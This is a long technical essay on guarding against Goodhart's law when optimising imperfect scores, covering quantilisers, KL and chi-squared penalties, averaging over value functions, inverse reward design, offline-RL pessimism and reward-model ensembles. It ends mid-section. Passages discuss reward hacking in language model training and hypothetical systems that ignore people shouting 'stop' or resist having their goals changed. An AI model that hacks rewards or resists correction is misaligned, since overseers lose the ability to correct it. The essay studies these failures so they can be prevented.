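A decision-maker who expects some scores to be badly wrong can avoid picking the highest. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the designs experienced engineers would produce. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.01 and the city has ten thousand such designs, it picks at random from the hundred highest-scoring ones.

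The rule guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution. For any kind of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the city picked at random from that distribution. With q at 0.01, a disaster with a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the rule. This holds even if the city doesn't know what the disaster is or how the scores might be wrong.

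In the earlier example with 1 per cent duds, all the duds are in the top fraction, so the guarantee is exact.

| q | Chance of picking a dud | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

A quantiliser therefore still needs a sensible q. With the best q, it does somewhat better than best-of-n, which never got above 1.53 in this example.

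Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it can't make any answer more than n times as probable as before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst case as a quantiliser with q at 0.1. If the scores are perfectly accurate and follow a standard normal curve, the quantiliser's pick is worth 1.75 on average and best-of-10's is worth 1.54. Best-of-10 does better if both methods have to stay within the same KL divergence. At a divergence of 1.4, its average is still 1.54, but the quantiliser's falls to 1.28 because q has to rise to about 0.25. Which method is better depends on whether the chooser is more worried about rare disasters or about moving too far from the trusted distribution on average. Some versions of best-of-n also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score before choosing.

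### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually limit optimisation differently, by maximising the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/λ), so a smaller λ allows more optimisation. If scores are perfectly accurate and normally distributed, this is the most efficient of the three methods, and a divergence of 1.4 gives an average value of about 1.67.

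This method fails because of the 1 per cent of duds. Moving all the probability onto them raises the average score by 100 but produces a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty can prevent this only if λ is above about 22. With a penalty that strong, the policy barely favours good candidates over ordinary ones, raising their average value by less than 0.05. No choice of λ gives an average value above 0.03, whereas a quantiliser can reach 1.7. Quantilisers and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so a score of 100 counts for no more than a score of 6. Capping all scores at 5 before applying the penalty would raise the best achievable value to nearly 0.6.

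*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this failure. If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the reference policy. When the errors have light tails, policies under weaker penalties can achieve arbitrarily high true value.

For example, suppose that once in a trillion attempts, the reference policy produces an answer with a mistaken score of a million. A new policy does so once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves the same. Its average score rises by about 1,000, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02, so the penalty is small. Users would find the new policy practically as good as the old one, despite its much higher score.

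Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs to which existing reward models gave extreme scores. The tails they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring about those models, but heavy tails are common in other kinds of data, and a reward such as money earned or page views could easily have them. Even with light tails, a penalty may not work well. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it was no more useful than stopping training early.

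A different measure of distance gives a stronger guarantee. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that proxy and true value have a known correlation r under the reference policy. If both are in units of their standard deviations, then

gain in true value ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared change in relative probability under the reference policy. It rises much more sharply than the KL divergence when rare events become much more likely. For a quantiliser, it equals 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy's scores follow a normal curve. Picking from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75 and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. Picking from the top hundredth raises the proxy by 2.67, but the true value could fall. Laidlaw and colleagues report that a penalty based on this divergence prevented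 reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four realistic settings, including language model training.

### Where to set the limit

All these guarantees depend on the trusted distribution. If one in a thousand of the engineers' designs would fail disastrously, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 could raise that risk to one in ten. The trusted distribution also has to contain good options, because a quantiliser can only choose from the best options already in it. The essay *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* recommends starting from a model of human behaviour. It warns against starting from uniformly random plans, because finding a useful one would require very heavy selection.

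Small risks add up when a system chooses many times. A risk of one in 10,000 every day comes to about 31 per cent over ten years. Harm can also multiply across the steps of a plan. If a quantiliser picks each of three steps separately from the top tenth, and the steps are harmful only in combination, the expected harm could rise by a factor of 1,000. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes applying the limit to the whole plan, so that the three steps together are selected no more strongly than a single step would be. It also acknowledges that a quantiliser might build or become a system that maximises without any limit.

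The same essay proposes setting q from evidence about the scores. The chooser tests the value estimates on ordinary actions, calculates an upper bound on their average error, and allows more optimisation when the bound is lower. Such bounds can be very loose. For a program that reads handwritten digits, the essay cites an upper bound of about 16 per cent on an error rate that is actually about 1.8 per cent. A chooser who relied on a bound that loose would restrict the search far more than necessary and might be tempted to ignore the limit. The test also reveals little about situations that never occur among ordinary actions.

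A reader commenting on the essay points out that almost any sensible penalty is the best defence against some set of possible errors. The choice between a quantiliser and a distance penalty therefore depends on which set most resembles the actual errors in the scores.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, because training never captures their intentions exactly and nobody has a mathematical description of the gap. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The premise is persuasive, but not knowing where harm begins also makes the limit hard to set. The paper also claims that strong optimisation will plausibly turn against its designers by default. The tail results do not establish this, since with independent errors the outcome falls only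 to average.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a designer would have to give a highly capable system to make a fixed goal safe. The amount is at least 1/p multiplied by a term that compares the required performance with the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. p is the highest probability with which the system could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over the environments it might face. If values run from −1 to 1, an arbitrary goal yields at most 0.01 and the designer requires 0.5, the second term is about 2.3 bits. The designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) if p is one in a million, or about 290 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion.

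The calculation assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. Human preferences have far more structure. If people dislike one flood, they will probably dislike the next, so a real designer might need much less information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results, which agrees with the rise and fall in the simpler examples.

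A chooser who cannot tell where the peak lies can still compare the losses from stopping too early and from searching too long. Suppose the dud rate is either one in 100 or one in 10,000. Stopping at 22 candidates gives an average value of 1.5 at the first rate and 1.9 at the second. Continuing to 900 gives almost nothing at the first rate and 2.9 at the second. If the two rates are equally likely, stopping at 22 is better on average, 1.7 against 1.5. Continuing to 900 is better on average once the chooser is more than about 60 per cent confident that the rate is one in 10,000.

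## Averaging over several possible value functions

Another proposal changes what the system maximises, whereas quantilisers and distance penalties only restrict how hard it pursues the score. The system considers several value functions, which are rules that give every outcome a value. It assigns each function a probability of being right and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. The coastal city might give 60 per cent to a function that counts only avoided flood damage, 30 per cent to one that also counts the fish, and 10 per cent to one that counts flood damage, the fish and the view from the promenade.

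Supporters of the proposal hope that such a system will hedge by avoiding plans that are excellent by one standard and terrible by another. Whether it does depends on what the chooser knows about the proxy's errors and how quickly returns diminish for each kind of value.

### When the errors cancel

Write the true value of an option a as the proxy's value plus an unknown error:

μ(a) = V(a) + e(a)

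Suppose the chooser has no idea which way the proxy errs, so that every possible pattern of errors is exactly as likely as its mirror image. The average error is then zero for every option, and the average true value of a is V(a). Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a system that maximises this average behaves exactly as if the proxy were the truth. If the mangroves are equally likely to be worth 25 or 65 million euros and the levee 35 or 45 million, the averages are 45 and 40 million, and the system still chooses the mangroves. It would make the same choice if the error bars were ten times wider.

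This is consistent with the case for shrinkage, in which doubt does change the choice, because the two assume different kinds of error. Shrinkage is for estimates that average out to the true value. In Armstrong's case, the possible true values average out to the proxy's value, so the proxy already includes any correction towards a prior, and the system should expect no disappointment on average.

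People who worry about Goodhart's law usually hold the stronger belief that pushing a proxy to its limit does harm, which makes the errors asymmetric. Suppose an extreme plan scores 10 on the proxy and business as usual scores 4. The plan's true lead could differ from 6 by +3, −3, +9 or −9 with equal probability, so it is still 6 on average. If the system also takes into account that the extreme plan is actually worse, only the −9 error is possible. The true lead is then −3, so the system chooses business as usual.

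However, this knowledge rules out only one plan. Unless similar plans have similar errors, the system can move on to the plan with the next highest score, about which it has learned nothing. *The reverse Goodhart problem* also records a dispute about whether errors should tend in one direction. For every proxy V that overstates the true value μ, there is a mirror-image proxy, 2μ − V, that understates it by the same amount. One commenter calls this cheating, because only someone who already knew μ could construct the second proxy. The objection is fair, but it means the case for expecting overestimates depends on how people arrive at their proxies rather than on the algebra.

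### Spreading a budget over what might matter

Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) illustrates the effect of a little more knowledge with an AI system that has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables. The system knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Spending x on a variable raises it from zero to the square root of x, so spending 200 raises it to about 14.

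The best plan divides spending so that one more unit would add the same expected value whichever variable it went to. At any given level, a variable with a 10 per cent chance of mattering brings a tenth of the expected gain of one that certainly matters. With square-root returns, the system therefore spends a hundredth as much on it. The table gives the total level of the 105 variables that people care about.

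| Plan | Spent on each known variable | Spent on each other variable | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known variables only | 200 | 0 | 71 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 105 |
| Best plan for the average | 67 | 0.67 | 122 |
| Best plan if the system knew which 100 matter | 9.5 | 9.5 on each of the 100, 0 on the rest | 324 |

The best plan for the average does much better than the simple proxy, even though it spends 600 of the 1,000 on variables that nobody cares about. But it recovers only about a fifth of what the simple proxy loses compared with full knowledge.

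The hedging depends on the square root. If returns were linear, each unit spent on a known variable would add 1 and each unit spent elsewhere would add 0.1 on average, so the whole budget would go to the five known variables. Mildly diminishing returns barely change this. When the level is x to the power 0.9, an uncertain variable gets one ten-billionth as much as a known one.

A system with linear returns may be right to ignore the less likely possibilities. Suppose two value functions favour incompatible outcomes and nobody yet knows which will turn out more probable. Supporters of either could accept a rule that gives all the resources to the more probable one, particularly if a compromise would waste some. People find this result alarming because they doubt that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is as good as one with both.

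The example makes the system's task easier in other ways too, by assuming that someone has already listed all the variables and that people can only want each of them to be higher. If people were equally likely to want a variable higher or lower, the expected gain from raising it would be zero, and the cancellation result would apply again. The post also covers variables that are much harder to raise, which a system that maximises the average almost entirely neglects. To prevent this, Armstrong replaces the expected average of the variables that matter with the expected level of the lowest one. With forty of these harder variables, the chance that people care about none of them is only about 1.4 per cent, and under the new objective the system raises all the variables together.

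In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong distinguishes variables that add value roughly in proportion to their level from necessary ones, which destroy all value if they fall below a minimum. For example, a world without conscious minds might have no value however good the rest of it looked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate variables are necessary, but the system doesn't know which. Letting one candidate fall below its minimum then carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. A system that maximises average value will take that risk if doing so raises the value in the remaining cases by more than about 11 per cent.

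A system that judged every plan by the worst of the possible value functions would refuse such a trade, even if only one of a trillion trillion candidates were necessary, which seems absurd. Armstrong argues that any good reason for extra caution could be included in the average, though he admits he has not fully proved it. He also concedes that Goodhart's law remains a problem if the list omits a key variable or puts one in the wrong category. Getting the number of important variables somewhat wrong does less damage.

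### Learning how much people leave out

The system also needs a source for its probabilities. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines a robot that crosses a grid and loses a point for every turn it takes. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, and the robot avoids the baby but smashes some vases. They could add a penalty for vases too, but they will always have forgotten something else.

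Armstrong suggests treating the baby as an example of the things people value. From a sample of labelled objects, the robot infers that people care about one unfamiliar object in six, and that crushing an object they care about loses 10 points. A nine-turn route over two unfamiliar objects then has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. Avoiding one of the objects is worth one extra turn, but not two.

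People may underestimate how many things they care about. In Armstrong's story, they first say they care about one object in twelve, then raise this to one in nine and one in six after seeing the damage. The true figure is one in three. A robot that noticed the repeated corrections could go straight to one in three. A detour of up to three turns would then be worthwhile.

In the comments on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how the system would discover the error if its designers had assigned probability 1 to some kind of computation having a value of exactly zero, when it was in fact terrible. Every other value would then have probability zero, which no evidence can raise, so ordinary Bayesian updating would never correct the error. Armstrong acknowledged that the last part of the proposal was underdeveloped.

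Wei Dai also objected that the system would permanently waste resources on things that people might value but don't. Armstrong considers this waste acceptable if values have diminishing returns and the alternative is probably a disaster. The budget example supports him under its assumptions, since the system wastes most of its money and still gets a better result. But averaging alone gives the system no reason to cooperate if people later work out what they want and try to change its goal. Wei Dai added that a system committed to the mixture might resist them.

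### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, found a way to derive the probabilities from the reward function that a designer writes down. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, mainly in the situations that the designer had in mind. Their assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

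P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in training)

The average is over the behaviour that the stated reward produces, and β describes the designer's competence. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

For example, a designer tests a robot on a map of dirt and grass and writes a reward that favours dirt. If the designer preferred grass, this reward would have produced bad behaviour in the tests, so the robot can be fairly sure that the designer doesn't. But the map had no lava. A true reward of −10, 0 or +10 for lava would have led to the same behaviour on this map, so the robot can't tell from the designer's reward which of them is right.

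The researchers tried this in a small simulated world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors that always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, and one of them registered lava as the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. It also did better than the literal robot when it had no lava detector, only fifty raw measurements of each square. All the methods did poorly when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

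The robot was cautious because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst case among a sample of rewards, which here was −10. If it had maximised the average instead, it would still have driven across the lava, because the average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0 when all three are equally probable. The researchers chose worst-case planning because, as they explain in an appendix, only the mean of the possible rewards matters when a system maximises expected reward.

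Planning for the worst case requires measuring the candidate reward functions against a common reference point. If one candidate gave every route 100 points less than the others did, it would be the worst case for every route and would decide the choice alone, even though subtracting the same number from every route doesn't change which one is best. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by measuring each reward relative to the average conditions in training, which encourages the robot to stay in familiar conditions.

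The experiment measured only how often the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They also say the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw each type of ground only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the three colours would describe what the designer wanted.

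Later methods gather more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then treats each one as an observation of the true reward. A city planner could score schemes for a sheltered bay and an open beach in the same way, without finding one formula for both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the 2017 assumption about designers and requires only that the system can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain. The user's answer could distinguish lava from gold, which caution alone cannot do.

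### Whether a mixture is only another proxy

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) argues that averaging does not solve the underlying problem. If one slightly wrong value function is dangerous to maximise, a weighted average of several may be another slightly wrong function with the same danger. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but Demski sees no reason to think it would never fail.

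The first step of the argument is correct, because a weighted average of value functions is itself a value function. Marklund and colleagues' minimum on the information a designer must supply therefore also applies to such averages, as long as the weights stay fixed. They also relax their assumption of independent values by letting groups of outcomes share the same value. The minimum then depends on how reliably the system can bring about some outcome in a chosen group. Grouping does not reduce this minimum if all the outcomes in a group are possible in exactly the same environments, and they expect something like this in practice.

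But some groups are much broader. If the system could reach the group "the district stays dry" half the time, the minimum in the earlier example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 5. With a minimum that low, specifying a safe goal may be practical, though any given goal could still be unsafe. How well a mixture can work therefore depends on how far people's judgements about one outcome apply to others.

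Demski next objects that the guarantees for Bayesian learning usually require realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. Without it, a system may consistently overestimate values despite repeated evidence of the error, because none of its hypotheses allows for that pattern. A calibrated learner would correct an error that had occurred many times, but not one that appears only at extreme values it has rarely encountered. Demski doubts that people even have one true value function for the hypotheses to include.

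Even if the true function is among the hypotheses and has a large weight, the system may still choose a very bad plan. Suppose every function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 49 per cent. One plan scores 1 on the true function and 0 on all the others, for an average of 0.49. Another scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others, for an average of 0.51, so the system picks it, though it is the worst possible plan by the true function. Only a weight above one half rules this out. The true function might well have a smaller weight, because human values are complicated and many learning methods favour simple hypotheses.

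This is a worst case, and Demski expects plausible hypotheses to agree a good deal because they all have to fit the same evidence. But that evidence comes mostly from ordinary situations, and heavy optimisation leads to unusual ones, where the hypotheses are more likely to differ.

Armstrong replied in the comments that the worst case assumes roughly linear returns. If the true value function falls steeply when people lose something important, the system will avoid taking all of it away. If two value functions compete for the same resources and the true one has a weight of 10 per cent, the protection it gives depends on the shape of the functions.

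| Both functions are | Share of resources for the true function |
|---|---|
| linear | 0 |
| square roots | 1.2% |
| logarithms | 10% |

With square roots, the true function still reaches 11 per cent of its highest possible level. With logarithms, losing everything would be infinitely bad, so the system always avoids it. Armstrong's reply therefore holds for functions that really are this steep and that the system represents correctly. It doesn't protect anything missing from the hypotheses, and Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary.

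Another exchange in the comments is about a system that is evenly divided between wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It could make an object that counts as both, but Demski points out that it will prefer to gamble on one or the other if the combined object takes too much material. With linear returns, the system has a reason to satisfy both hypotheses as long as the combined object takes less than twice the material of a single paperclip or staple. Above that threshold, it fills the world with whichever of the two takes less material.

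These examples also assume a common scale. If the city's first value function is in euros and its second in cents, the second counts a hundred times as much in the average for no good reason. The city can rescale each function to run from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on the most extreme outcomes it considers possible. Without rescaling, most of the effort tends to go to whichever function is easiest to increase by a large amount, so one that counted mangrove seedlings could easily outweigh one that described a good life for the residents.

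Armstrong proposes to meet the realizability requirement by defining people's preferences as the result of a specified process, so that the right answer is among the hypotheses by definition. This guarantees a correct answer to the question the process defines, but not that people would be happy with that answer.

### Doubt that disappears with learning

On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes this difficulty precise by distinguishing people's true values, the formal target that the designers give the system, and the system's current estimate of that target. A system that is unsure about its target may act cautiously, and its designers hope that it will be most unsure where the target differs from people's true values. But learning brings the estimate closer to the target, not necessarily to those values.

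Yudkowsky's example is a system whose target is whatever human brains want, under some technical definition. At first it knows little about brains, so it treats what people say, such as a warning not to kill the cat, as evidence about the target. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that the target, as defined, is best achieved by giving everyone heroin. When people shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new about the target, so it carries on.

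Suppose the target overstates the true value of an option by 5, and each observation of the target has an error bar of 10. After one observation, the system's error bar is 10, which is wide enough to cover the mistake in the target. After 100 observations, the error bar is 1, but the target is still wrong by 5. The estimate is more accurate than before, but a system that relies on its error bar for caution is now far too confident.

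The argument doesn't apply if the target is right, because then the lost caution was unnecessary. It also assumes that the system was cautious because it was uncertain about the target. A system that simply maximised the average might have driven through the lava from the beginning. The conclusion is strongest for a very capable system with a fixed target, since such a system can both resolve its uncertainty and search widely enough to find where the target is wrong.

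Armstrong describes a kind of doubt that would remain after the brain scan. He calls it fuzziness, because even complete knowledge of the universe and of human brains would not settle exactly where some concepts begin and end. Yudkowsky anticipates this kind of proposal and warns that if no evidence can change the system's doubt, shouting "stop" will not change it either.

Data could remove some of the doubt but not all of it, though. In the calculation above, the designers could add a permanent error of 5, making the error bar √(10²/n + 5²) after n observations. It would fall from about 11 to about 5, and people's reactions would still move the estimate. But to choose that 5, the designers need to know roughly how wrong their target is. If they set it too low, the system will still become overconfident. If they set it very high, Yudkowsky expects that the system might never act, or that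 its programmers would get tired of the delays and switch off the caution wherever it seemed unnecessary. A wide search would then find the cases where the caution had been needed.

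## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A system that maximises an average over value functions avoids doubtful plans only if the average happens to count against them. A more direct way to make a chooser cautious is to mark down every option in proportion to its error bar:

score = estimate − k × error bar

Statisticians call this score a lower confidence bound. If the errors are normal and the error bars are right, an option's true value is above its score about 84 per cent of the time when k is 1, and about 98 per cent of the time when k is 2. The city's levee has an estimate of 40 million euros and an error bar of 5 million, while the mangroves have 45 million and 20 million. With k at 1, the levee scores 35 million and the mangroves 25 million, and the levee scores higher for any k above one third. The engineers have to choose k for this calculation, but they don't need a prior.

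### Setting the penalty by the number of options

Dearnaley bases k on the number of options. Among 40 options with independent normal errors, about two estimates will be off by two error bars or more, and one of those is likely to be too high. If the options are similar in value, that overestimate will probably rank first, so he subtracts two error bars from every estimate before choosing. For 200,000 options, he subtracts five.

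In effect, the rule sets k so that, on average, one estimate is at least k error bars too high. That gives 1.96 for 40 options and about 4.4 for 200,000, so a k of five is slightly more than the rule requires. With 40 options and a k of 1.96, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one option is worth less than its score. To be 95 per cent sure that no option is worth less than its score, a chooser needs a k of about 3.0 for 40 options and 5.0 for 200,000.

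Options far behind the leader shouldn't count, because no plausible error could put them first. Dearnaley therefore narrows the field in rounds. The chooser calculates k for the full list, draws a range of k error bars on either side of each estimate, and keeps the options whose ranges overlap the leader's. The shorter list has a smaller k, so repeating the step with narrower ranges may eliminate more options. Suppose a thousand options have estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100, each with an error bar of 1. The full list gives a k of 3.09, which leaves 62 options. The next two rounds leave 43 and then 40, and the process stops there with k at 1.96. A million options with the same spacing also end up as 40, so adding hopeless options doesn't change the result.

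Dearnaley admits that real errors are unlikely to be independent and normal. When options share some of their error, there are fewer independent chances of a large overestimate, so k should be smaller. This also keeps k finite when the chooser is setting the height of a floodgate, where there are infinitely many possible heights but neighbouring ones have almost the same error. Errors can also have fatter tails than the normal curve, for instance because the prior was badly wrong, and this matters most for long lists. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, 40 options still need a k of only about 1.8, but 200,000 need about 35.

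In the earlier example with five good and five bad options, someone who picked the highest raw estimate got a bad option about 90 per cent of the time. Dearnaley's k for ten options is 1.28, which reduces this to about 25 per cent. A k of 2 reduces it to about 5 per cent, and a k of 3 to about 0.3 per cent. Shrinkage with the right prior did slightly better still, but it led to bad choices again when the prior was more than three times too wide. The penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't use a prior.

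### Where the penalty and shrinkage disagree

Shrinkage raises low estimates and lowers high ones, whereas a penalty lowers all of them. Shrinkage gives a posterior mean, which is what an option is worth on average, while subtracting a penalty gives a lower confidence bound, which the option's value will probably exceed.

Suppose the city has already corrected its estimates of the value of a storm gate and a dune for the optimiser's curse. The gate's corrected value is 20 million euros with an error bar of 10 million, and the dune's is 12 million with an error bar of 2 million. If the council goes by these posterior means, it builds the gate. If it subtracts two error bars from each, the gate scores 0 and the dune 8 million, so it builds the dune and gives up 8 million euros of value on average. If the errors are independent and normal, the gate has about a 78 per cent chance of being the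 better scheme. The optimiser's curse cannot justify building the dune, because the correction has already removed the average disappointment.

Distrust of the error bars could justify a penalty. Suppose the gate's raw estimate was 40 million, and the city lowered it to 20 million, halfway to a prior mean of 0, because the error bar and the prior standard deviation were both about 14 million. If the real error bar was twice as wide, the corrected value should have been 8 million. Correcting the same mistake for the dune would lower its value only from 12 million to about 11 million, so the dune would be the better choice. But a city that knew its error bars were half the proper width could double them instead of subtracting a penalty.

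The council may also dislike risk, and accept a lower average in exchange for a narrower range of results. This reason is weaker for someone who makes many independent decisions. A hundred gates would be worth 2,000 million, with an error bar of only 100 million because independent errors mostly cancel, and a hundred dunes would be worth 1,200 million, with an error bar of 20 million. After subtracting two error bars, the gates score 1,800 million and the dunes 1,160 million. A planner who applies the penalty to each site separately rejects every gate, even though gates score higher when the penalty is applied to the whole programme.

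Or the council may have promised a lender that the scheme will be worth at least 8 million. The dune has about a 98 per cent chance of reaching that value, and the gate about 88 per cent.

Dearnaley applies the penalty to doubt about an estimate, not to chance. In the earlier dice example, both bets are worth 10 euros on average. The bet on the fair die carries no penalty, even though nobody can predict the roll, while the bet on the factory die has an error bar of about 22 euros. He accepts that the distinction between doubt and chance makes no difference when deciding whether to take a single bet. He argues that it matters when choosing among many bets, because some of the doubtful ones will look better than they are. That is true of raw estimates, but if the 10 euros is already a correct posterior mean, as it is here, a longer list of bets gives no further reason to lower it.

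### Learning from data that nobody can add to

Guarantees matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, and cannot try actions itself. A program that can act will eventually correct its overestimates, because it tries the overrated actions and gets poor results. Many such programs even add the error bar to the estimate to encourage these trials. An offline program also chooses overrated actions, but it gets no new data to correct its estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, pessimism, as the reverse of adding the error bar. The program lowers its estimates wherever it has little data, even though it may then avoid some excellent actions.

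*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single decision. The value estimate for each action is its average reward in the records. If individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of N rewards has an error bar of 1/√N, so an action tried only once can easily have the highest average. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and appears a hundred times, while twenty others are worth 0 and appear once each. A program that picks the highest average chooses a worthless action about 97 per cent of the time. If it first subtracts two error bars from each average, it does so about 5 per cent of the time.

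The guarantee for a single decision takes one line to prove. Let Γ be a penalty large enough that every estimate V lies within Γ of its true value μ. Let b be the action that is truly best and c the one with the highest penalised score. Then

μ<sub>c</sub> ≥ V<sub>c</sub> − Γ<sub>c</sub> ≥ V<sub>b</sub> − Γ<sub>b</sub> ≥ μ<sub>b</sub> − 2Γ<sub>b</sub>

The middle step holds because c has the highest penalised score, and the other two hold because the errors are no larger than Γ. The program therefore loses at most 2Γ<sub>b</sub>, which depends only on how well the records cover the best action. Without the penalty, the limit would be Γ<sub>b</sub> + Γ<sub>c</sub>, and Γ<sub>c</sub> can be very large if the program chooses an action that rarely appears in the records.

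When there are several decisions in a row, Jin and colleagues' algorithm starts from the last one and works backwards. At step h, it values action a in state s as

Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ<sub>h</sub>(s, a)

and picks the action with the highest Q. Jin and colleagues prove that

value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × E<sub>best</sub>[Γ<sub>1</sub> + Γ<sub>2</sub> + … + Γ<sub>H</sub>]

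where H is the number of steps. E<sub>best</sub> is an average over the states and actions that the best policy would go through. In words, the learned policy falls short by at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path. The records can say almost nothing about bad actions as long as they cover the good ones well. For a widely studied class of problems, in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the researchers also prove that no method could improve much on this guarantee. With good coverage of the best path, four times as much data halves the limit.

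The proof requires the records to come from the same process the policy will face, so it would not cover a city that tested mangroves in a calm bay and planted them on an open coast. It also requires Γ to be large enough for every state, action and step at once, with a stated probability such as 95 per cent, so Γ, like Dearnaley's k, has to grow with the number of possibilities. The limit on the loss can also be too loose to be useful. If the city sets Γ at two error bars, it loses at most 20 million euros if the levee is the better scheme, but could lose up to 80 million if the mangroves are better.

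An unnecessarily large Γ makes the program avoid good actions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two ways of calculating it. The cruder way divides the largest possible total reward by the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records. The better way divides the standard deviation of the results after the action by the same square root. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, an action appears 400 times, and the results after it have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Ignoring constants, the cruder penalty is 5 points and the better one is about 0.5.

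### Error bars for reward models

Best-of-n resembles offline learning because the reward model has finished training before the search begins. If the model overrates an answer, that answer can win, and nothing corrects the score. But an ordinary reward model gives each answer a score without an error bar, so developers who want to subtract a penalty for uncertainty have to estimate the uncertainty some other way.

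One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models, using different data or random starting points for each, and measure how much their scores disagree. The models tend to agree on answers like those in their training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles are small because reward models are expensive to train. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71 per cent.

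Developers can also measure how far an answer lies from the reward model's training data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, statistical theory gives the error bar directly, and it is wide for answers whose combination of features is rare in the data. Third, developers can use a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. Some versions treat only the weights in the model's last layer as uncertain, which takes little extra computation.

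These error bars are useful only if they are calibrated. The standard training method records only which of two answers people chose, so a single record looks the same whether people prefer that answer 51 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping data on how strong each preference is and training the model with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

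### Mean, minimum, and mean minus variance

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a flashy answer 8 points and the other two give it 2, while all ten give a plain answer 6. Averaging the scores favours the flashy answer, by 6.8 to 6, while using the lowest score favours the plain one, by 6 to 2. Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance is 5.76 for the flashy answer and 0 for the plain one, so which answer wins depends on the multiple.

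Hahami and colleagues show how one formula connects all three rules. Imagine an opponent who can replace the believed distribution of an answer's score, p, with a worse distribution Q. For each change, the opponent pays a price of T times the KL divergence between the two. The robust score is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

robust score = min over Q of {average score under Q + T × KL(Q, p)} = −T ln E[exp(−score/T)]

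If p is a normal curve with mean m and variance σ², the opponent does best by sliding the whole curve down by some distance d. The divergence is then d²/2σ², so the total is

m − d + Td²/2σ²

This is lowest when d = σ²/T, which gives

robust score = m − σ²/(2T)

T is called the temperature. If it is very high, the opponent can't change the probabilities, and the robust score is the mean. If it is close to zero, the opponent can move all the probability to the lowest score in the ensemble, and the robust score is the minimum. The table shows both formulas applied to the flashy answer.

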